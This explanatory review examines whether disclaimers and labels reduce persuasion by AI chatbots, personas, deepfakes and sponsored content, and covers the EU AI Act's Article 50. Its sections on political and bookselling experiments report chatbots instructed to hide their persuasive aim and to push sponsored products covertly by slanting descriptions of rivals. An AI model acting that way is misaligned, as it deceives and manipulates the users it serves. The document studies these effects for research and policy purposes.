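# Do Disclaimers Neutralize Persuasion by AI Personas and Role-Play?

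## What a disclaimer tells people, and how to measure whether it works

A disclaimer is a notice that gives people a fact about a message or its source that should change how they take the message. AI companies put disclaimers on ordinary chatbots, AI companions (chatbots built for a continuing personal relationship with the user) and role-played characters (invented or borrowed personas that a language model speaks as). Some laws now require them. The hope is that people who have read the disclaimer can use or enjoy the conversation without picking up unjustified beliefs from it. Researchers have tested some parts of this idea on AI systems and other parts only on older media such as advertising and fiction.

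A chat screen might have a small-print notice along the top that the character is an AI and that its words are fiction. Underneath, a character named Captain Reyes tells the user that flying at night is far more dangerous than flying by day. The captain adds that in thirty years as an airline pilot, all the worst near misses came after dark, and explains that at night pilots lose sight of the horizon and crews are tired.

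The notice should stop the user believing in the captain, the thirty years and the near misses, if she ever did. It has no bearing on whether the claim about night flying is true, because that claim concerns real aircraft and its truth doesn't depend on who makes it. A careful user would end up believing what she believed about night flying before the conversation, adjusted by however much the stated reason is worth once she has looked into it.

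### Five kinds of disclaimer

An AI-identity label discloses only that the speaker is an AI or that a machine made the content. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) showed one group of participants a card explaining that they were about to talk to "an AI chatbot, not a person". A reasonable person can infer from this that the speaker has no career or memories of one, but not much about whether a given statement is true, because machines produce both true and false statements. People seem to read the words this way. According to MIT Media Lab's *How should AI-generated content be labeled*, people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China associated "AI generated" with how content was made, and "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content.

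Pictures are different because a photograph is evidence that a camera was there, and a viewer who learns that a model made the picture loses that evidence. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed Americans social media posts with misleading AI-made images. In their first experiment, a plain "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, and a "manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27. An AI-identity label on an image therefore acts partly as a warning that the image is fake, which it does not do on a paragraph of reasoning.

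A fiction label marks the content as invented. Character.AI, for example, tells users to "Treat everything it says as fiction", according to the terms archive ConductAtlas. The reader should conclude that nobody is vouching for any of the content, but not that the opposite of each statement is true, since novels contain plenty of accurate geography.

A falsity warning is about one item. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) warned viewers that a video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video" before showing them a local official who seemed to admit taking a bribe. A fake confession is not evidence of guilt or innocence, so a sensible viewer should go back to not knowing. The researchers labelled the midpoint of their guilt scale "impossible to say" for this reason. If a warning says that the claim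 itself is untrue, viewers should believe the claim less than they did before they saw the video.

An intent disclosure reveals that the speaker is trying to persuade, and of what. A second group in the study by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr saw the same card with the added sentence "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The card also gave the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the one to hide its purpose. Each of the chatbot's facts may be accurate, but they are all selected to support one side, so the reader should distrust the overall picture more than any single fact.

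Last, a fallibility notice states that the source can be wrong. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth* describes the chatbot as "not always right" and asks users to verify important information. Microsoft's *Hugging Chat*, a page of design guidance, praises a chat interface for always displaying the line "Generated content may be inaccurate or false". Because the same line appears under right and wrong answers, it cannot help users tell them apart. At most, it gives users who didn't already expect chatbots to make mistakes a reason to trust every answer a little less. Microsoft also cautions that measures against overreliance can backfire, and advises designers to test them on their actual users.

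Real notices often combine several of these, and then an experiment can measure only the combination.

### Four conditions

A disclaimer can completely neutralize a message only if people notice it, learn something new from it, use that information when they judge the message, and still connect the disclaimer with the message when they recall the message later.

Noticing is the easiest to check, though asking people afterwards whether they saw a notice produces some false positives. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 97.8% of those who got the AI-identity label reported seeing it, but so did 29.5% of those who never had one. These false reports hardly matter when almost everyone who got the label remembers it, but they would matter a great deal in a study where half the participants recalled one.

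The same experiment almost entirely failed the second condition. The label was accurate and prominent, but it was redundant because 98% to 99% of participants in every group, labelled or not, knew they had been talking to an AI chatbot.

A disclaimer can also fail to reduce persuasion when it tells people something new. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, had 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. Among readers who saw no label, 31% thought an AI had written the text, 39% thought a human had, and the rest were unsure. The AI label was therefore news to most people who saw it, and 94.6% of those who saw it believed it, but their opinions moved about as far as those of the other participants.

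The third condition is strange because people can accept a disclaimer and then reason as if they had never seen it. In Clark and Lewandowsky's first experiment, 52 of the 75 viewers who got the warning agreed that the video was fake. Of those 52, 28 (54%) still judged the official guilty and cited what he said in the video. In a comparison group, which saw a version in which background noise drowned out the incriminating words, 12% did so. The official was fictional, and the researchers concede that some viewers may have been answering within the story.

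A message can gain influence over time as people stop connecting it with their reason for doubting it, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. Most experiments on AI disclaimers cannot detect this because they measure beliefs minutes after the message. Wittenberg and colleagues put a distracting task between the post and the belief question, but participants still saw both in one sitting.

### Remaining influence

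A single number can express how much of a message's effect gets past the disclaimer. It takes three average beliefs, all on the same scale:

$$\text{remaining influence} = \frac{\text{belief with message and disclaimer} - \text{belief with no message}}{\text{belief with message alone} - \text{belief with no message}}$$

Suppose researchers ask people how sure they are, from 0 to 100, that night flights are more dangerous. The average answer is 50 among people who never meet Captain Reyes, 62 among those who chat with the captain and see no notice, and 56 among those who chat and see the notice. The captain's effect is 12 points without the notice and 6 points with it, so the remaining influence is 6/12, or one half. Zero would mean full neutralization, and 1 would mean that the notice did nothing. The value can also exceed 1 if the notice makes the message stronger, or fall below zero if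 people overcorrect.

A drop from 62 to 56 shows that the notice did something, but measuring how much of the effect remains requires a group that saw no message. If that group averages 56, the notice removed the whole effect, but if it averages 50, half remains. Clark and Lewandowsky criticize earlier deepfake studies for comparing viewers who got a warning with viewers who did not, without such a baseline. Their own second experiment had one. On a guilt scale from −3 to +3, the comparison group averaged −0.29, viewers of the deepfake with no warning 2.14, and viewers with the specific warning 0.62. Warned viewers were therefore 0.91 above the comparison group and unwarned viewers 2.43 above it. Dividing the first difference by the second shows that about 37% of the effect remained. This estimate is imprecise because the groups had only 34 to 48 people each, and uncertainty in the numerator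 alone gives a range of roughly 9% to 66%.

Before-and-after scores can stand in for the missing group. Each person's answer before the message serves as the no-message belief, and remaining influence becomes the average shift with the disclaimer divided by the average shift without it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured support for a policy this way on a 100-point scale. The shift was 12.6 points with no disclosure, 13.1 with the AI-identity label and 6.3 with the intent disclosure added, which works out at 104% and 50% remaining. (Support for a policy is an attitude, not a factual belief, and the two need not move together.)

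The shortcut assumes that opinions would not have changed without the message. This is mostly safe in a survey lasting a few minutes, although people may change their answers because they are asked the same question twice or guess what the researchers want. It is not safe at all over several weeks, because other events can change opinions too. The shortcut is also unsuitable for a fictional official about whom nobody has a prior opinion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr borrowed their procedure from Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), who estimated persuasion against a control group in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*.

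The fraction is also unreliable when the message barely persuades anyone. If the captain moves people by one point, half a point of noise changes the fraction by 50%. Researchers therefore tend to pick persuasive messages. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose 60 issues on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, so their result holds for issues of that sort.

### When "no significant difference" means no effect

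Many studies of disclaimers report that the notice made no significant difference. This does not show that the notice had no effect, though readers often take it that way. Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that a non-significant result means only that the data would not be surprising if the true effect were zero. The same data might be equally unsurprising if the effect were moderate and the sample small. He found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and in almost all of them the claim rested on a non-significant test.

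An equivalence test assumes that an effect is large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. The researcher first names the smallest effect that would matter, say 4 points in either direction, and then runs two one-sided tests. The first checks whether the data rule out an effect of −4 or lower, and the second checks whether they rule out +4 or higher. If both succeed, the true effect is very probably between those limits, and the researcher may treat it as too small to matter. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval fits entirely between the limits. A study can also fail both the ordinary significance test and the equivalence test, in which case its result is inconclusive.

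Narrower bands require larger samples. According to the tables in Lakens, a study needs about 70 people per group for an 80% chance of excluding a difference of half a standard deviation. For the same chance of excluding a fifth of a standard deviation, it needs 429 per group, and for a tenth, 1,713.

Two experiments on AI-identity labels give an upper estimate of how much a label reduces persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues found a difference of 0.11 points between labelled and unlabelled messages, with a 95% interval from −1.73 to 1.96, and acknowledge that they may have missed a small real effect. The messages moved people by 9.74 points on average, so the label could have removed up to about 18% of that, and a larger reduction is unlikely. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr decided in advance to treat any effect within ±3.7 points as equivalent to none, and their 90% interval ran from −1.97 to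 2.08, well inside that range. The range was arguably too wide, since 3.7 points is 29% of the chatbot's whole effect, and a label that removed a quarter of the persuasion would have passed the test. But the interval is narrower than the range, and the label plausibly removed at most about 16%.

### Argument and testimony

A disclaimer should not always reduce a message's persuasive effect to zero, the target assumed so far. Captain Reyes's remark about horizons and tired crews is an argument, which anyone can check and which is as good or bad from a chatbot as from a pilot. The remark about thirty years of near misses is testimony, which is worth only as much as the witness, and here there is no witness. Courts treat the two differently as well, since a judge has to weigh a paid barrister's argument but has reason to distrust a witness who was paid for his evidence. A disclaimer should therefore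 remove the effect of the testimony, but not necessarily the effect of the argument.

Someone who sees an AI-identity label and is still persuaded by a sound argument has made no mistake. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), a philosophical paper, observes that people ordinarily check an AI's factual reports and adjust their trust in them, as they would with any testimony, but weigh its arguments on the merits. Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot can testify. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) examines the thesis that chatbots can make genuine assertions and sometimes already do. If that thesis is wrong, a person who takes a chatbot's word is trusting its track record, roughly as she would trust a thermometer's, and a fictional captain has no track record to trust.

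In practice, persuasion mixes argument with testimony, and more of it is testimony than first appears. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an unconstrained model made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation and a constrained version made about 12, and the number of claims correlated closely with how far people's views shifted. Users are unlikely to check 37 claims during a chat, so they may follow the reasoning well while taking nearly every premise on the speaker's word.

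Gallegos and colleagues suggest that their messages stayed persuasive when labelled because fact-based writing tends to persuade regardless of who wrote it. But they had corrected the factual errors by hand beforehand, so ignoring the label did readers no harm. People who ignore the label on an uncorrected chatbot could be misled by its errors.

### Belief, trust, attachment and reliance

Remaining influence can apply to any outcome measured on a scale, but a result for one outcome does not carry over to another. Belief is what a person takes to be true. Trust is the confidence she expresses in the source. Reliance is acting on its advice. Attachment is a bond with the character. A user may know that her companion is software and still grieve when the company shuts it down.

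In experiments, a disclaimer can affect these differently. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a study in which people who learned that an AI had written some advice rated the source as less competent, yet were just as willing to use the advice. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, a warning made a video seem less reliable and more fake, but only partly reduced its effect on judgments of guilt. Measuring trust alone would have overstated how well the notice worked in both cases. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured a separate outcome, warmth toward a chatbot, on a 100-point scale. The intent disclosure lowered warmth by 5 points, while the AI-identity label left it about the same. A conversation of two to six turns is too short to reveal much about attachment.

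Behaviour is the hardest of these to measure. In the study by Wittenberg and colleagues, the "AI-generated" label lowered belief but left people's stated willingness to share the post nearly unchanged (−0.04 standard deviations, with an interval that spans zero). Even that result covers only what people said they would do. To study reliance, researchers have to observe what people do with the advice.

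## Labels on advertising: who notices them and what they change

Researchers have been running experiments on advertising labels for longer than on AI disclaimers. Much of that work concerns native advertising, paid content designed to look like the unpaid content around it. For example, a bank might pay for an article about banking by phone that a news site runs in its usual layout. Often a small label is the only sign that the bank paid. The label reveals less than a full intent disclosure would, because readers have to work out that someone wants to persuade them, and of what.

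Researchers usually explain the effect of these labels with the persuasion knowledge model, which the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. People learn how others try to influence them over years of dealing with salespeople and advertisements, but they can use this persuasion knowledge only if they recognize an attempt at persuasion. Once a reader who took the banking article for journalism recognizes it as advertising, she sees a bank praising its own line of business. She can then discount the article, argue with it, get annoyed or stop reading, but she may also decide that phone banking sounds useful. The model allows for this too, although most studies of labels look for resistance.

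A label therefore works only if the reader notices it, realizes that she is reading an advertisement, and resists. The losses at each step compound. Suppose one reader in ten recognizes the advertisement, and recognition halves its effect on her. The label then removes 5% of the advertisement's effect on the whole audience, so the remaining influence is 95%.

### Most readers miss the advertisement

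Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018), in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions*, had 800 American adults read a 515-word article about the popularity of smartphone banking in the US. The article was a real advertisement sponsored by Bank of America, shown on a page from the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal or Vox. Most participants saw a labelled version. The researchers then asked whether the page had contained any advertising and, if so, where it was and how participants had recognized it. Only 9% of those who read a labelled version identified the article as advertising.

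The label's wording and design affected how many readers recognized the advertisement. Only 3.4% did with the words "partner content", compared with 9.8% with "sponsored content" and 12.0% with "paid advertisement from" and the bank's name. Plainer wording can therefore triple recognition, but almost nine in ten readers will still miss the advertisement. Large type on a red background doubled recognition compared with pale grey type, from 5.5% to 11.0%. Including the bank's logo also seemed to help (10.5% against 6.6%), though that difference could be due to chance.

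The 9% figure is probably somewhat too low. Amazeen and Wojdynski point out that some people may have taken "advertising" to mean banner advertisements and answered no, even though they understood who had paid for the article. Younger and better-educated readers recognized the article as advertising more often.

A label's position, as well as its wording, affects whether readers recognize an advertisement. *Going Native* (Wojdynski and Evans, 2016) tested 12 versions of a native advertisement, varying the label's wording ("advertising", "sponsored by", "brand voice" or "presented by") and its place on the page, according to FIPP's *Consumers can't tell native ads from editorial content*. More readers recognized the advertisement when the label contained "advertising" or "sponsored", and when it was in the middle or at the bottom of the article rather than at the top, where publishers conventionally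 put it. Eye tracking showed that 40% of readers noticed a label at the top, 60% one at the bottom and 90% one in an outlined box in the middle, the marketing news site Netimperative reported.

Yet in this experiment and others like it, fewer than 20% of readers typically identified the sponsored article as advertising. Many people must have looked at the label without realizing the article was an ad. One reason is that the usual wording is unclear. Surveys that Amazeen and Wojdynski cite found that many people do not know that "sponsored" means somebody paid for the content.

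Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, got a more hopeful result in a small laboratory study, *Blurred Lines* (2017). They revised the disclosures on real search and native advertisements to follow the agency's own guidance. More people then recognized the advertisements, though some still did not. Warning readers about a persuasive technique before they meet it, known as inoculation, may also help. In *Saving Media or Trading on Trust?*, Amazeen and Muddiman raised recognition with a form of inoculation.

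On social media, people scroll quickly and have learned what advertisements look like. *Blending in or standing out?* (2025) describes an eye-tracking study in which 152 Instagram users in Germany scrolled through a mock feed of 8 sponsored and 21 ordinary posts for up to 110 seconds. On average, their eyes rested 5.0 times on a sponsored post and 6.5 times on an ordinary one, and they spent about a quarter of a second less on the sponsored posts. When people looked early at the label or at a button such as "shop now", they often lost interest in the rest of the post. In interviews afterwards, some participants said they felt misled by the discreet labels, and others said they had noticed them only late.

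This suggests that labels can also work by prompting people to scroll past an advertisement, so that they never have to resist its content. But the study cannot show how much of the difference came from the labels, because the sponsored posts were real advertisements and the ordinary ones were photographs from the researchers' friends and families. People may just prefer looking at personal photographs.

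### What changes once people see the label

A label can be redundant even when people notice it. In *This Post Is Sponsored*, Boerman, Willemsen and Van Der Aa (2017) showed 409 people in the Netherlands a Facebook feed containing a post with a picture of the footballer David Beckham drinking Illy coffee. The post came from either Beckham's account or Illy's, with or without the word "Sponsored" under the account name. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the post was advertising on a seven-point scale.

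For Beckham's post, the average was 4.98 without a label and 6.07 among people who noticed one. For Illy's post, it was 6.07 without a label and 6.13 with one. People could already tell that Illy, a coffee company, was advertising its product, so a label was needed only to make the footballer's motives clear. An AI-identity label is redundant in the same way for people who already know they are talking to a chatbot.

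People who noticed the label on Beckham's post, and so recognized the post as advertising, also tended to distrust it and be less willing to like or share it. The estimated effect on willingness to share through this route was a drop of 0.27 points on a seven-point scale. Few people wanted to share the post anyway, as average willingness across the study was 2.27.

These results describe attentive viewers, because Boerman and colleagues dropped from the main analysis 133 of the 225 people who got the label (59%) after they did not recognize it when shown it again. Across both accounts, people who noticed the label scored 0.58 points higher on recognizing advertising than people who never had one. With everyone included, the gap is about 0.13 points. Dropping people also weakens the comparison, because those who notice a label may already have been more alert to advertising. The 133 who missed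 it had the lowest average of any group, 5.34, which is consistent with this, although a statistical check for this kind of selection found no sign of it.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) is the best source for the average effect across many such studies. It combines 473 results from 61 papers and 57 separate data sets, covering television, films, games, blogs and social media. It expresses each result as a correlation between the presence of a label and the outcome. Because correlations are hard to picture, the table also gives the equivalent difference between labelled and unlabelled groups in standard deviations, assuming groups of equal size.

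| Outcome | Correlation with having a label | Approximate difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the content as advertising | 0.255 | 0.53 |
| Understanding that it is meant to persuade | 0.257 | 0.53 |
| Resistance (scepticism, critical thoughts, feeling deceived) | 0.110 | 0.22 |
| Credibility of the message or source | −0.132 | −0.27 |
| Attitude to the brand | −0.108 | −0.22 |
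| Intention to buy or otherwise favour the brand | −0.023 (not significant) | −0.05 |

Labels improve people's recognition of advertising by about half a standard deviation, lower their opinion of the brand by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and barely change what they intend to do. The persuasion knowledge model would lead one to expect this weakening from recognition to intention. The estimate for intentions rests on 19 data sets and more than 137,000 people, so a large average effect is unlikely. People who saw a label were also better at recognizing the brand later, which regulators did not intend (a correlation of 0.286, though from only four data sets).

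None of these figures gives remaining influence, because the meta-analysis has no comparison group that saw no sponsored content.

Eisend and colleagues also examined what makes labels stronger or weaker, and wording again mattered. Labels with the word "advertising" raised recognition about twice as much as other labels (0.418 against 0.204), and labels that mentioned the intent to persuade raised understanding of that intent about twice as much (0.449 against 0.203). Neither wording significantly increased the damage to the brand. Labels gave children and adolescents almost no help in recognizing advertising. The correlation between a label and recognition was 0.019 for minors, compared with 0.300 for adults. Adults' opinion of the brand fell, while that of minors, if anything, rose slightly.

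Timing produced the largest differences. When the label came after the content, its correlation with attitude to the brand was −0.348, compared with −0.048 for labels at other times. For credibility, the figures were −0.423 and −0.014. People who learn at the end that they have been reading an advertisement may feel tricked and think less of the brand, whereas an early label gives them less reason to feel that way. If so, a late label would punish advertisers without necessarily helping readers weigh what they read. The timing result deserves some caution because the researchers tested dozens of combinations of condition and outcome one at a time, and a few would look significant by chance. Studies with late labels may also differ from the others in ways besides timing.

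Recognizing an advertisement and understanding its purpose seem to have separate effects. In a statistical model of these effects, people who recognized the content as advertising remembered the brand better but did not like it noticeably less, while people who understood that the content was meant to persuade them did like the brand less. If that is right, recognizing an advertisement does little to reduce its effect on attitudes unless the viewer also thinks about what the advertiser wants. But the model relies on correlations between people's answers, so it cannot prove which came first.

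*Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content in Blogs* (van Reijmersdal, Fransen and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments on how people resist persuasion. In the first, 118 students read a food blog about an easy casserole made with a branded mix. In the second, 134 people read a running blog that recommended a brand of earphones. For half the readers in each experiment, the text included a bold notice in the middle. The food blog's notice said that the brand had paid for the blog "to persuade you", so it combined a sponsorship label with an intent disclosure.

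In both experiments, readers who got the notice were more likely to see the blog as advertising. Those who saw it that way reported more counterarguing (doubting or refuting what they read) and more irritation and anger. Readers who were more irritated tended to have a lower opinion of the brand in both experiments, but counterarguing was linked to a lower opinion only for the earphones. The researchers suggest that the casserole blog made hardly any claims about the product, which left readers with nothing to refute, while the running blog listed several advantages of the earphones.

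This chain of effects is plausible, but each step is weak. Multiplying the standardized coefficients along the significant routes gives a total effect on brand attitude of about −0.10 for the casserole mix and −0.08 for the earphones, close to the average in the meta-analysis. The irritation was also mild, averaging 2.3 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment. Because the questions about the brand came before the questions about resistance, some readers who disliked the product may have concluded afterwards that they had been arguing with the blog.

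### A chatbot that sells books

The advertisements in these studies were fixed, but a chatbot can adapt its pitch to the customer. Its recommendation is also part of the answer she asked for, so she cannot simply scroll past it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested the effect of labels in that setting. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 well-liked titles and promised them the book they chose. The software secretly selected one in five of the displayed books at random to be sponsored.

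One group used an ordinary search page that put the sponsored books first. The others talked to a shopping assistant running on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. For the second group, the assistant listed the sponsored book first and described every book neutrally. For the third, it was told to push the sponsored book hard and never mention the sponsorship. It pushed just as hard for the fourth group, but these participants were warned beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and they saw a "Sponsored" label on each of those products. For the last group, the assistant was told to persuade subtly enough to avoid suspicion.

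| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Kept the book over $1, before debriefing | Kept it after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Same, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
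| Chatbot told to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, close to the search group's rate, so the search page hardly steered anyone. People using the persuasive chatbot picked sponsored books nearly three times as often as the search group, a difference of 38.8 percentage points. With the warning and labels, the difference was still 33.1 points, so about 85% of the influence remained. Using the neutral chatbot as the baseline gives 83%, so the result does not depend on comparing a chatbot with a search page.

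The drop of 5.7 points was not statistically significant, but the researchers designed the study to detect differences of about 10 points, and the standard error on this one is 3.5. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 12.6 points to a rise of about 1.2, so the warning and labels plausibly removed between none and about a third of the effect. Full neutralization is far outside that range. The comparison is also weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to get the disclosure. They recruited both groups from the same online panel, but the group that got the open hard sell without labels took part in January 2026 and the labelled group in February.

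A detailed disclosure of intent cut a political chatbot's persuasion by about half. The bookselling disclosure may have done less because a label on the sponsored book gives shoppers no reason to doubt a lukewarm description of its rivals. The assistant wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on its rivals. It also added caveats to the rivals or described them flatly. Those two tactics predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than any form of praise did, though this is only a correlation because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation.

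The assistant was still instructed to push strongly, and the labels hardly changed its tactics either, except that it occasionally presented the sponsorship as a mark of quality.

Only 39.9% of the people who had both the warning and the labels reported noticing any bias in the recommendations. Salvi and colleagues also scored how accurately people could name the promoted books, counting anyone who reported no bias as zero. The average was 17.9% for the open hard sell, 35.1% with the disclosure and 9.5% for covert persuasion. Some people may have seen the labels and still reported no bias, since a shopper could read "Sponsored" on a book and accept the assistant's praise as fair. The researchers similarly suspect that people registered the label without using it to judge the advice. With the disclosure, people who did notice bias identified the promoted books with 87.3% accuracy.

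When the persuasion was covert, the assistant wrote less one-sided descriptions and fewer people chose a sponsored book. But people still chose one nearly twice as often as with the search page, and they noticed bias barely more often than with the neutral chatbot.

After choosing a book, participants could swap it for a dollar. They could decide again once the researchers had explained the experiment and revealed which books were sponsored. In the group with the labels, about 155 of 400 people first kept the book. After the explanation, 23 of them took the dollar, and 3 others switched from the dollar to the book. The net fall of 5 percentage points matched the fall in the two groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade without disclosure. People who had already read that the chatbot would promote certain books thus reacted as though they were learning this for the first time, perhaps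 because only the explanation called it manipulation.

Salvi and colleagues conclude from the keep rates that the chatbot had created genuine conviction. Persuaded shoppers kept their books at least as often as others, but most people in every group preferred the dollar, so few were strongly attached to what they had picked. The stakes were also low, because the sponsored book was one of five that matched the shopper's request, all from lists of popular titles. Someone who saw the label and took the book anyway may have lost nothing. Ignoring a label would do more harm when choosing a loan or a medical treatment, and the experiment does not show whether people would take more notice of it then.

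### Labels on retouched photographs

Unlike a sponsorship label, which identifies who paid for the content, a label on a retouched photograph concerns the content itself. Since 2017, French law has required advertisers to put the words "photographie retouchée" (retouched photograph) on commercial pictures of models whose figures they have digitally made thinner or fuller. The aim is to keep viewers from comparing themselves with bodies that do not exist. The label is therefore a direct test of whether telling people an image is unreal stops it from affecting them.

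*Labels to Prevent the Detrimental Effects of Media on Body Image* (Danthinne, Giorgianni and Rodgers, 2020) reviewed and pooled experiments on labels disclosing that an image was retouched, and found no good evidence that they protect viewers' body image. This result concerns how people feel about their own bodies, so it does not show that viewers still believed the picture. A likely explanation is that the harm never depended on belief, since a woman can know that an editor narrowed the model's waist and still compare her own with it.

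## Labels that say a machine made the message

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a company that provides a chatbot must design it so that people learn, by the start of the first interaction, that they are talking to an AI. This notice is an AI-identity label. A company whose system generates text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a form that software can read, such as a watermark or hidden data in the file. People don't see these marks, so they can affect beliefs only if a platform detects them and displays a label.

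Another rule requires businesses and public bodies that use AI to visibly label deepfakes and any AI-written text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. People who post AI content in a private capacity are exempt.

The European Union's Digital Omnibus, a law of July 2026 that amended the AI Act, delayed only one part of Article 50, the machine-readable marks. Even that delay applied only to systems already on the market before 2 August, and it ended on 2 December 2026. The duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI began on schedule. (The longer delays in the Omnibus, to December 2027 and August 2028, concern high-risk systems.)

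The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that an AI notice should help people make informed decisions, avoid relying too much on the system and "calibrate their trust" in what it produces. A line buried in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a vague word such as "assistant". One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, although AI companions and other riskier uses will probably need reminders. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

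A provider may leave out the notice if it is obvious that the user is dealing with an AI. The Commission interprets this exception as covering only cases with almost no doubt. A provider cannot use it for a chatbot open to the general public if children, elderly people or others might not realize that they are talking to an AI. Companies must therefore show the notice to many people who do not need it, like the participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial, nearly all of whom knew that they were talking to a chatbot. Showing it to everyone makes sense as a way to reach the few who don't know, but it will barely change the chatbot's average influence. If 2% of users are mistaken and the notice removes all of the chatbot's influence on them, about 98% of its influence across all users remains.

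### Policy messages and debunking chatbots

Gallegos and colleagues ran the clearest test of a label on persuasive text. They picked four proposals that most Americans have no firm views on: research into geoengineering, importing medicines, paying college athletes, and making social media platforms liable for content. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a message in favour of each. The researchers told some readers that the message came from an "expert AI model" trained in US policy, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about its author.

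The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the readers who saw either label, 92.0% believed it. Yet the labels made no significant difference to people's support for the policy, their confidence in that opinion, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

Compared with no label, the AI label plausibly removed at most about 18% of the average shift in support. The comparison with the human expert label is less precise. Support rose 1.04 points less under the AI label, with a 95% interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. The best estimate is therefore that people discounted the AI's message by about 11% of the average shift, though a 30% discount is possible. When the researchers excluded the 86 people who had not believed their label, the gap grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance, but excluding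 people after the experiment can make the groups less comparable. Among older participants, support rose 3.13 points less under the AI label than under the human expert label.

Calling the model an expert may also have given readers a reason to trust it along with the reason to doubt it, and Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that the two could have cancelled out. The notices that Article 50 requires don't call the AI an expert. The participants came from an online panel whose members are relatively familiar with AI-written text, so the result may not hold for people who know less about AI. They took part in July 2024, and opinions of AI may have changed since then.

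Article 50 might not require a label on these messages. The researchers corrected the factual errors by hand, and a publisher who did the same and took editorial responsibility would probably be exempt.

The speaker's identity might matter more in a conversation than in a single message. Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. Their 955 participants discussed a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief with a language model that argued against it. The researchers described the model to some participants as an AI and to others as a human expert. The conversations weakened the beliefs, and the description made no significant difference.

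A much larger body of work supports the same conclusion. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 randomized experiments with 53,977 people. AI and human communicators were equally effective at changing perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, but AI was less effective at changing people's intentions. This is weaker evidence about labels, because the AI and human communicators may not have delivered the same messages. Still, it makes it unlikely that messages are generally much less persuasive when they come from a machine.

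### Experiments in which the label mattered

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, studied 3,861 British adults from a panel recruited at random from postal addresses, a better sample than most studies use. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, on a page that looked like BBC News. For half, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence."

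The label lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and interest in learning more about the policy by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. It barely changed support for the policy (−0.022 points on a five-point scale) or general concern about misinformation. It reduced the credibility of a one-sided article no more than that of a balanced one.

Wang and colleagues conclude that labels need not weaken policy messages much, but their data support only part of this. The reported p-value implies that the label could have reduced support by up to about 0.11 points, which is small. But everyone in the experiment was given an article, and the researchers did not measure support beforehand, so they cannot tell how much the article persuaded anyone. If it moved people by only a tenth of a point, the label could have removed the whole effect.

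The drop in perceived accuracy is harder to reconcile with the American experiment, which found none. Familiarity with AI probably explains some of the difference. Before showing the article, Wang and colleagues gave a random half of their participants a short, neutral explanation of generative AI. The label lowered the article's credibility by about 0.08 points in that half, compared with about 0.24 among the rest. In mid-2024, when the study took place, around half of the participants who were asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. The page design may matter too. Readers of what looks like a BBC article expect a journalist to have checked it, and the label removes that assurance. The American messages had no named author or publisher to begin with.

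In a Chinese experiment published in the *Journal of Science Communication*, AI labels made people worse at telling accurate posts from false ones. Lin and Zhang, in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, asked 433 people to rate the credibility of eight short posts about food safety and health, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were accurate and four repeated rumours that scientists had debunked. The survey software randomly added a red line at the top of some posts stating that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The label lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised that of false posts.

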